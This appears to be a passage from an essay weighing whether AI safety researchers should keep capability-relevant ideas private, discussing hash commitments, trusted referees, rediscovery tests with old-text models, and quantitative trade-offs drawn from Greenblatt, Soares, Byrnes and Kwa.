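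He proposes treating an idea as dangerous only if it is new to the field, has no use for safety, and is backed by strong evidence that it works at scale and improves AI more than a typical paper at a leading conference. This would produce more feedback. But few safety groups can afford to test anything at scale, so the rule would let them withhold almost nothing, not even ideas that a large company could test in a week.

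People who keep their ideas private don't necessarily overrate them. Soares, by his own account, guarded his ideas even though he expected most of them to fail. If each of 20 ideas has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64%, so a researcher who can't tell which ones will work has a reason to guard them all. But if the true chance is 0.5% for each idea, the chance that any of the 20 works is below 10%, and a researcher who never tests her ideas has little way of learning which figure is closer to the truth.

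### Sealed descriptions

A researcher can arrange to prove later that she had an idea by a certain date without revealing it now. She needs a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, gives a number that takes 64 characters to write down. The same text always gives the same number, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the number to the text, or to find two texts with the same number. The procedure, called a *hash commitment*, has five steps:

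1. She writes a precise description of the idea.
2. She adds a long random number. Without it, someone who suspected what the idea was could hash likely descriptions until one matched.
3. She computes the hash of the description and the random number together. She publishes only the hash, in a place that records the date and that she can't alter afterwards.
4. She keeps the description and the random number exactly as they are.
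5. After someone else publishes the idea, she releases both. Anyone can compute the hash again, and if it agrees with the published one, she had written the description by that date.

People on the forum LessWrong have sealed predictions like this since at least January 2011, and some have suggested doing the same for ideas about how to build AGI. George, a pseudonymous AI worker, has built a website for sealed claims (*Sealed predictions: a solution*). A user writes a claim and a public hint, then picks a date for the site to reveal the claim and the random number. Users can't delete claims, because otherwise they could make many similar ones and remove those that turned out wrong. George asked people to test the site and had received little feedback.

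The site is unsuitable for capability ideas as it stands. Before encrypting each claim, the site sends the text to an OpenAI service that checks for harmful content, so a safety researcher would be giving her idea to one of the companies she wants to keep it from. George acknowledges that he could read sealed claims early. The site also opens claims on a fixed date, whereas a withheld idea should stay sealed until others have published it.

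Even a perfectly kept seal proves only that a text existed by a certain date, not that the idea works or that the researcher thought of it herself. People can still dispute whether her description matches the later paper, though less easily if she wrote it precisely. She may also have sealed many other guesses. Someone who seals 100 ideas, each with a 3% chance of coming true, has a 95% chance of being able to reveal at least one success. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes each person has published and what became of the rest.

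Publishing the number of hashes can also reveal a group's progress. If a group that normally seals one idea a year suddenly seals six, outsiders learn that it has found something. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem began with little more than a rumour of this kind. The group could hide its activity by publishing a hash every Monday, whether or not it had anything to seal, but then outsiders couldn't count its real ideas.

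### A trusted referee

The trusted third party that Chan suggested could keep the complete list of sealed ideas, including the failures, and do the counting. If it knew the machine learning literature, it could also tell a group at the start if someone had already published its idea. That would provide some of the feedback that Millidge finds missing.

The people best able to judge capability ideas mostly work in the capabilities field. Millidge also expects any small circle of trusted insiders to get more requests than it can handle. A referee who holds the secrets of ten organisations could leak them all at once. Sealed descriptions would limit this risk if the referee opened each one only when a possible match appeared, but feedback would then come later, and the referee could not check whether the unopened ideas were any good.

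A referee also could not see discoveries that companies keep private. Companies could seal dated records of their discoveries too, which would eventually show when they first had an idea. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes solution gives them some reason to do so. There is no public sign that any safety organisation or AI company has set up such a register for capability ideas, with or without a referee.

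With a register, a statistician could estimate how long ideas stay secret even if researchers added them at different times. For each year of an idea's age, she would divide the number of rediscoveries in that year by the number of ideas still secret when it began, as in the example above. Subtracting the result from one gives the chance that an idea stays secret through that year, and multiplying these chances gives the share of ideas that stay secret for any given time. In the example, the share after three years is 0.75 × 0.87 × 0.92, or 60%, which matches 12 ideas out of 20. This method, called *survival analysis*, came from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends.

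A register of private ideas can show how long secrets last only if ideas don't leave it for reasons connected with their chance of rediscovery. Researchers might well publish an idea themselves when they sense that others are getting close. The remaining ideas would then be those with little competition, and secrets would seem to last longer than they do.

The register would also have to be large. The typical error in an estimated rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of rediscoveries, or 35% for 8 rediscoveries and 10% for 100. If 40% of ideas reappear within three years, getting 100 rediscoveries in that time would take 250 withheld ideas, and the safety community probably doesn't have that many worth writing down. By the end of the three years, AI systems might be doing much more of the research, so the measured rate could already be too low.

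### Models that have read only old text

Researchers could avoid waiting years by training a language model only on text from before a discovery and checking whether it generates the idea. If a model trained on nothing written after 2019 often generated the idea of step-by-step prompting, anyone who looked could probably have found it easily.

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), asking a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Removing one idea from modern text is also hard, because later ideas depend on earlier ones. To test whether a model could reinvent angular momentum, for example, a researcher would have to decide whether to delete the mathematics that physicists now use to write it down.

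Several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English texts published before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. Their early results are on easier tasks. They measured how well the model predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. When shown examples of computer programs, the model could write only very simple ones, mostly a single line long. If such a model failed to invent the helicopter, the most likely reason would be that the model is too weak, so the failure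 would reveal little about how hard the helicopter was to invent.

Later knowledge also gets into the training data by accident, through misdated files and modern introductions to old books, and makes discoveries look easier than they were. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts, yet the model can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a smaller model trained on old physics texts, the training data for the standard version of its base model included some material from after 1900.

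For capability ideas, the models would need cutoffs in the past 15 years. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a series with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 and another of twelve models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Their developers wanted to test forecasts using models that hadn't seen later data. The twelve models are the size of the smallest GPT-2, less than a tenth as large as the version OpenAI once withheld, and can't be expected to produce research ideas. A stronger model limited to text from before 2017 would also have much less to train on than one trained today.

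Researchers have therefore tested stronger models with looser controls. In *Sci-Reasoning*, Liu, Harmon and Zhang (2026) gave four language models the earlier work behind each of 77 papers chosen for talks at a leading AI conference in 2025. Each model had ten attempts to propose the new paper's idea. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, succeeding for 49% of the papers, while the other three succeeded for 30 to 43%.

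This suggests that anyone who has the right papers could come up with many good ideas in AI. But another model had picked those papers by reading the finished work, and choosing the right handful from many thousands may be most of the discovery. A language model also judged the matches, and it accepted a proposal if it pointed in a similar research direction. The result is therefore better evidence that other people would soon work on the same topic than that they would find the same idea.

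The model's memory is also a problem. Jiang restricted the search tool to papers from before June 2023, but the language model was trained on text up to December of that year. Jiang calls the six-month gap a safety margin, but it weakens the test, because the training text could have covered the first half-year of the work the model was supposed to anticipate. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (2026) gives some idea of how much such exposure helps. It tested whether models could name the earlier technologies that a new one would need. On a scale from 0 to 1, they typically scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher for discoveries from before their training ended than for later ones. The advantage on this task is modest, but remembering an idea probably helps more when the task is to propose it.

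A less ambitious test is to predict where discoveries will happen. Radaelli and Lynch (2025), in *The Statistical Validation of Innovation Lens*, mapped more than 30 million papers by content. For each month from 2010 to 2024, they used only earlier papers to predict which areas of the map would produce highly cited work in the next two years. In computer science, their predictions did about twice as well as a baseline that assumed researchers would stay close to existing work, but in mathematics they did no better. They tried many settings on the same years and reported ones that worked well, so the results may look better than they should. If the method holds up, a safety researcher could use it to learn whether her idea lies in an area that is about to become crowded, but not whether anyone there will think of it.

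An ordinary modern model could be used to test whether a secret idea is easy to rediscover, because it can't have read what nobody has published. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks the evidence from rediscovery tests. Rediscovering a known result is weak evidence, because the result may have been in the training data or influenced the design of the test. Limiting the model to information from before the discovery is better, and the strongest test fixes the question, the information and the system before anybody knows the answer. A safety group could come close to this by sealing a description of its idea, running an open-weight model on its own computers, and asking it a few hundred times how to solve the general problem. If the idea turned up in one answer out of 50, the group should expect others to find it soon. Someone who doesn't know the idea would need to write the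 questions, since it is easy to hint at an answer by accident.

The best private models are stronger than any the group could run, so their developers would have to question them. *Hashmarks* proposes a way for developers to check the answers without learning the secret. Experts publish hashes of the correct answers, and developers hash their model's answers and look for a match. This works for a chemical formula or a number, but not for an idea that people can word in many ways, because changing a single word changes the hash.

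Researchers would also need to convert how often a model proposes an idea into an estimate of how long the field would take to find it. An idea that appears in 2% of a model's answers might take the field a month or five years to find, depending on how many people ask the question, whether they recognise the idea as a good one, and whether they have the chips to test it. Researchers could calibrate the test on past discoveries that two groups made independently at known dates, and check whether models more often propose the ones that were repeated quickly. They would need models trained only on text from before the discoveries, yet strong enough to propose at least some of them.

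## Weighing the delay against slower safety research

A researcher who knew exactly how long her idea would stay secret would still have to decide whether the delay was worth slowing safety research. Safety researchers learn from each other's work, so when they stop publishing, they slow down the people they most want to help. If secrecy had no such drawback, even a week's delay would justify keeping the idea private.

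### Ten to one

Greenblatt answered Leake's appeal by comparing safety research with capabilities research, assuming for simplicity that researchers in both fields are equally able and have equally good ideas. More than ten people work on capabilities for each person working on safety, so if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that field would advance less than 10% faster. If they all stayed in safety but stopped publishing, and this halved their speed, safety research would slow by 50%. He found it very hard to see how publishing less could make sense for such a small community.

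Suppose keeping capability ideas private gives safety researchers 1 + x times as long before dangerous AI arrives, but slows their work by a fraction y. By then they will have done (1 + x)(1 − y) times as much work as they would have if the ideas had been published. With the figures in Greenblatt's comparison, x = 10% and y = 50%, this is 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so they would get 45% less done. If x is 10%, keeping ideas private helps safety research only when it slows the work by less than about 9%. If x is 1%, the limit is about 1%.

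The 10% figure favors the case for silence, because it is how much safety researchers could speed up capabilities progress by working on it full-time. Publishing safety research should speed it up much less, though one forum commenter guessed that norms about such things could change the speed by about 10%.

Safety researchers may be more talented than Greenblatt assumed. Chan thinks the average alignment researcher is better at machine learning than the average capabilities researcher, though probably not than those at the leading companies. But even if each safety researcher were as productive as three capabilities researchers, x would be at most 30%, and if silence halved their speed, they would still get 35% less work done. Making up for the halved speed would take an x of 100%, which means each safety researcher would have to advance capabilities as much as ten capabilities researchers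 do, just by publishing safety work.

The 50% is the weakest figure because Greenblatt simply assumed it, but a loss of about that size is possible. Suppose ten groups each spend half their time on tools and background results that the other nine also need. If they split this common work and share the results, each does a tenth of it, and a project that would take a group a year alone takes 0.55 years. Ending the sharing cuts their speed by 45%. If only a fifth of the work is common, it cuts their speed by 18%. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, but both are well above 9%.

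Greenblatt also treated effort as additive, so that 10% more people do 10% more research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks and recombine the results. A second copy of the same discovery adds almost nothing. This point mostly supports Greenblatt's argument. If a hundred times as many researchers do only ten times the work, as one of the earlier models assumed, 10% more people do about 5% more work. Researchers who have never met recombine their results through publication, so a field that stops publishing loses much of the benefit of having many members.

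However, safety researchers may contribute out of proportion to their numbers if they think differently from people at AI companies. Trammell makes a similar point about copies of one AI model, saying that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The growing use of AI in research has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) was doubling roughly every month. Unless safety researchers can afford to match that growth, their share of all AI research is shrinking, and so is the speed-up they could cause by publishing.

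### One exceptional idea

A single safety idea may matter far more than its share of the research suggests, and Greenblatt's critics gave learning from human feedback as an example. But if every researcher is equally likely to have an exceptional idea, at least ten out of eleven such ideas will come from the capabilities field. The possibility of exceptional ideas therefore doesn't refute his argument against staying silent in general, though it does support keeping a particular idea private.

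Suppose that publishing 100 safety papers would speed up capabilities progress by 1%, that one of them accounts for 80% of this, and that hiding all 100 would halve the speed of safety research. If each paper matters equally to safety, hiding only that one gains 0.8% more time and slows safety research by 0.5%, so it is barely worthwhile. If researchers can't tell which of ten papers it is and hide all ten, they gain at most 1% more time and slow safety research by 5%, which does more harm than good.

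Such papers might be found in unusual research. Soares thought this research less likely than mainstream work to bring AGI closer, but likely to bring it closer by more if it did, because someone else will probably have a mainstream idea within months or a few years. None of the known cases from interpretability looks exceptional in this way. H3, a model design that drew on Anthropic's work on induction heads, alarmed some safety researchers when it appeared, but Chan, commenting on *Interpretability externalities case study*, thought it shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction.

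### Work that needs years

Leake argued in the appeal that alignment is harder than building AGI and needs more work that people must do in sequence. If so, an extra year would help safety research more than capabilities research, and the delay could be worthwhile even if it made safety research less efficient.

Soares gave a numerical version in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if it also completes the other 900 person-years. Soares had in mind work like Einstein's theory of general relativity, for which somebody had to spend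 years rethinking the basic concepts. He also thought a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation, who learn the old one's flawed concepts and are young enough to replace those concepts.

But silence can slow the long pieces too. In this example they need 25 of the 26 years, so slowing them by more than 4% also makes success impossible. Silence might hardly affect a theorist who works alone, but it would hold back a new generation, which can't learn concepts that nobody has written down in public. Millidge observes that Einstein was a patent clerk in 1905, and could not have made his discoveries if physicists had circulated their work only among professors at a few elite universities.

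If Soares is right, keeping ideas private slows theoretical alignment research only a little. In his experience, a skilled newcomer to alignment usually starts a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one, and he sees no synergy between Yudkowsky's programme and Christiano's. Privacy does more to slow interpretability research, which he considers unusually well suited to gradual progress by many people.

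Readers of his note also objected that capabilities research may have sequential steps too, in which case a safety paper that speeds up only the other steps would not bring AGI closer. They argued that engineering projects can often absorb many people at once, as the rapid technological progress during wars shows. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Another reader pointed out that researchers can't reliably tell which tasks need the most time, so they may protect the wrong ones.

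The argument is also weaker when time is short. If dangerous AI is five years away, a 25-year task won't be finished in time even if silence gains a few weeks. Those weeks matter only if the work would otherwise finish slightly too late, or if something much larger, such as a treaty, provides most of the extra time. Some people hope that AI systems will do the alignment research very quickly instead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even then it matters how much time those systems have. Trammell's account of AI research supports this, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished, and running more copies of a model doesn't shorten that sequence.

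### Leaving an idea for others to publish

Byrnes, who keeps some of his own ideas private, argues that if others will soon find an idea, it isn't urgent to share it, though people often give the same reason for not hiding it. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), he imagines that he knows a secret X, a key ingredient of AGI that would also enable a colleague to work out a safety idea Y. If X is correct, somebody will publish it sooner or later, and she can work on Y then. Meanwhile, she can choose from many other useful projects or prepare for several possible answers. If X is wrong, she won't have wasted effort building on it.

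The earlier models allow a rough comparison between the delay from keeping X private and the safety research this slows. Suppose X would halve the cost of training a model, and the field would reach dangerous AI in three years if X were public. Suppose also that five of the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* need X for their project. Any delay would benefit all 600.

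| Average time until others find X | 6 months | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay to dangerous AI | 4 hours | 20 days | 70 days |
| Time gained by 600 researchers, in person-years | 0.3 | 33 | 115 |
| Time the five spend without X, in person-years | 2.5 | 7.8 | 13 |

The last row counts only the first three years. It also overstates the loss, since the five people can work on something else. If their second-best project is 80% as valuable, they lose a fifth of the amount shown. Waiting then looks clearly right for the two ideas that are harder to find. For an idea that others will find in about six months, waiting loses 0.5 person-years and gains 0.3, so sharing is slightly better. Quick rediscovery reduces the gain from waiting even more than it reduces the loss, though Byrnes is right that the loss is small.

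The table assumes that X works. If only one in 20 such ideas does, the average gain in the middle column falls from 33 person-years to 1.6. The loss to safety research may not fall as much, because an idea that fails to make training cheaper may still help somebody understand a model. If the five people who need the idea have a second-best project that is 80% as valuable, they lose about 1.6 person-years, which roughly equals the gain. More than five people may need the idea, which would make the loss larger.

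Waiting for others to publish X can leave too little time for safety work that depends on it. If AGI is five years away and a project that needs X takes three, others must publish X within two years. If they take two years on average, there is a 37% chance that they will be too late. If AGI is only three years away, the project has to start now. Byrnes lists kinds of safety work that take years no matter how many people join in, including conceptual research, building complicated tools, training new people, and persuading a field to accept a counterintuitive idea. Someone who needs X for such work has a strong case for learning it early. Byrnes also acknowledged in the same essay that there might be no important insights left to find, although he doubted it. Anyone who now believes this has little reason to postpone urgent work.

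The rule also depends on others publishing what they find. Byrnes answers that if a company such as DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its safety team can work on Y, and the company can go more slowly because its rivals don't know X. That may be too optimistic. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that the first AGI will by default be kept secret for some months from everyone but the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams. Safety researchers elsewhere would then still be waiting to learn X after the danger had begun.

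One of Byrnes's readers questioned whether delay is good at all. The reader counted three companies with access to the most powerful models, one of them focused on safety, and guessed that if AI began to automate research immediately, about a third of that research would be on safety. If five less careful companies caught up over the next two years, the share would fall to an eighth. This is an argument against long delays, because the few weeks gained by hiding an idea would be too short for five more competitors to catch up.

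Byrnes applies his rule selectively. He weighs each case, publishing some ideas and withholding others. He finds this stressful and says he will never know whether he chose correctly.

### What discretion cost one team

Thomas Kwa worked from September 2022 to September 2023 on a small team that Soares advised at MIRI. The team was trying to understand how an advanced mind pursues its goals. It kept its work private because its members thought Soares and Yudkowsky might have a way of thinking that helped with capabilities as well as alignment. They thought open discussion of the work might spread this way of thinking through the safety community to OpenAI. Kwa said Soares believed this most strongly.

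Kwa later estimated the risk, guessing that the way of thinking had a 15% chance of being useful. If it was useful, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was discreet and 50% if its members talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% with discretion and 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5% without it, a difference of about 5 percentage points, or 70% of the risk. Earlier, when he had more faith in the team's methods, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, and discretion would have reduced the risk from 22.5% to about 7%.

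Given these figures, a team might want secrecy even if it expected to fail. An inexperienced team has only a small chance of a major success. Kwa wrote that if talking about its work carried a fixed 15% chance of greatly advancing capabilities, whether or not the team succeeded, the project could easily do more harm than good.

But Kwa called all his numbers very rough, and said it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. The value of discretion also depends on how much sooner dangerous AI would arrive if the way of thinking spread, which he didn't estimate. If AI would arrive a year sooner, removing 5.25 percentage points of risk gains 19 days on average, or about 32 person-years for 600 researchers. That is more than a team of about six could have wasted in a year. If AI would arrive only a month sooner, the gain is 2.6 person-years. If it would arrive a year sooner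 but the chance of usefulness is 1%, the gain is 2.1 person-years. Rediscovery by others would reduce all these gains further.

In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a public conversation with two forum moderators, Kwa said the team had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). Nobody could repeat Soares's ideas outside the group without his approval. The team's own ideas were hard to separate from his, and working out which insight had come from which would have taken long discussions, so members shared very little. Soares also kept most of his detailed theories from the team because they were close to capabilities insights. Soares thought that if the team was good at research, it could do good work without these theories, and that otherwise it was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk of sharing them.

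Kwa also got useful criticism late. When the team finally talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to promise many easy discoveries. This also suggests that the team had less to hide than it feared.

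It is hard to say how much of the team's failure was due to secrecy. Its members also blamed inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems and difficulty communicating with Soares. Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. One confidential meeting in the first month might have been enough for the team to hear Shlegeris's objections without publishing anything.

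Kwa proposed that the team work openly at first and go private once its results were impressive, because a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. The team would have received criticism early. The risk is that others could finish the work from what the team had already published.

### Silence, a trusted network or publication

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares supported a compromise between silence and publication, in which members of a network across organisations would share their insights freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He admitted that sharing less widely hinders research.

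Sharing results privately within a network could give safety researchers much of what they get from publication. Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, another safety researcher, argued in 2023 that most of a project's direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of people working on similar topics. They suggested sending risky results privately to that group first, and publishing harmless ones widely.

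But a network also shuts people out. An unknown researcher can't easily join without publishing first, and the founders can't know who will have the next important idea. Millidge points out that if only the machine learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to learn about later advances, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been excluded.

Secrecy harms tools more than theories. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that technology improves because people use it, citing PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build neural networks. Thousands of people improved it by complaining, correcting a line of documentation or adding a small option. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone had good tools for looking inside their models by then. Soares agreed that openness could in principle improve the odds of survival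 even if it brought AGI closer, but he suspected that in practice it does not.

Secrecy can also damage the organisations that practise it. Millidge says access to secrets becomes a mark of status, and some people hesitate to pass on even published papers. A leader can claim to have secret reasons for a decision, and employees who are not allowed to share what they know with each other are less likely to notice misconduct. A network would spread these problems across several organisations unless somebody outside the leadership could check a leader's claims.

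It is also unclear how to build a system for sharing research privately. Leake said in 2024 that none existed. Readers suggested a forum that records who opens each post and blocks anyone who reads suspiciously many, or one that encrypts each post for chosen recipients. Others replied that a reader could copy the text from a screenshot, and that people lose their encryption keys. One sceptic thought that any network large enough to compete with the capabilities field would attract spies, but that a network split into cells small enough to keep them out would not be capable enough to solve alignment.

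Kwa's figures allow a rough comparison of the options. The first and last rows below extend his estimate by assuming that an idea never spreads if one person keeps it to herself and always spreads if she publishes it.

| Who hears the idea | Chance that it spreads, if useful | Overall risk | Who can find mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 0% | 0% | Only its finder |
| A small, careful team | 15% | 2.25% | Its members |
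| Many researchers, privately | 50% | 7.5% | Most of the relevant experts |
| Everyone | 100% | 15% | Anyone |

A well-run network would fall between the two middle rows. Going from silence to a small team adds 2.25 percentage points of risk and brings the first outside criticism, which is probably the most valuable. Going from private discussion to publication adds 7.5 points, mainly to reach newcomers, toolmakers and people no one had thought to consult.

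A researcher can share an idea with one colleague, then ten, and then publish it, but she can't take back a paper that thousands of people have read. She may not be able to fully take back an idea she has shared with ten people either, but they can still agree not to spread it further. This is a good reason to share gradually when she is unsure, as long as each step is short. Publishing later doesn't give other safety researchers back the time they spent without the idea. If 50 of them need it and she keeps it private for three years, they spend 150 person-years working without it.
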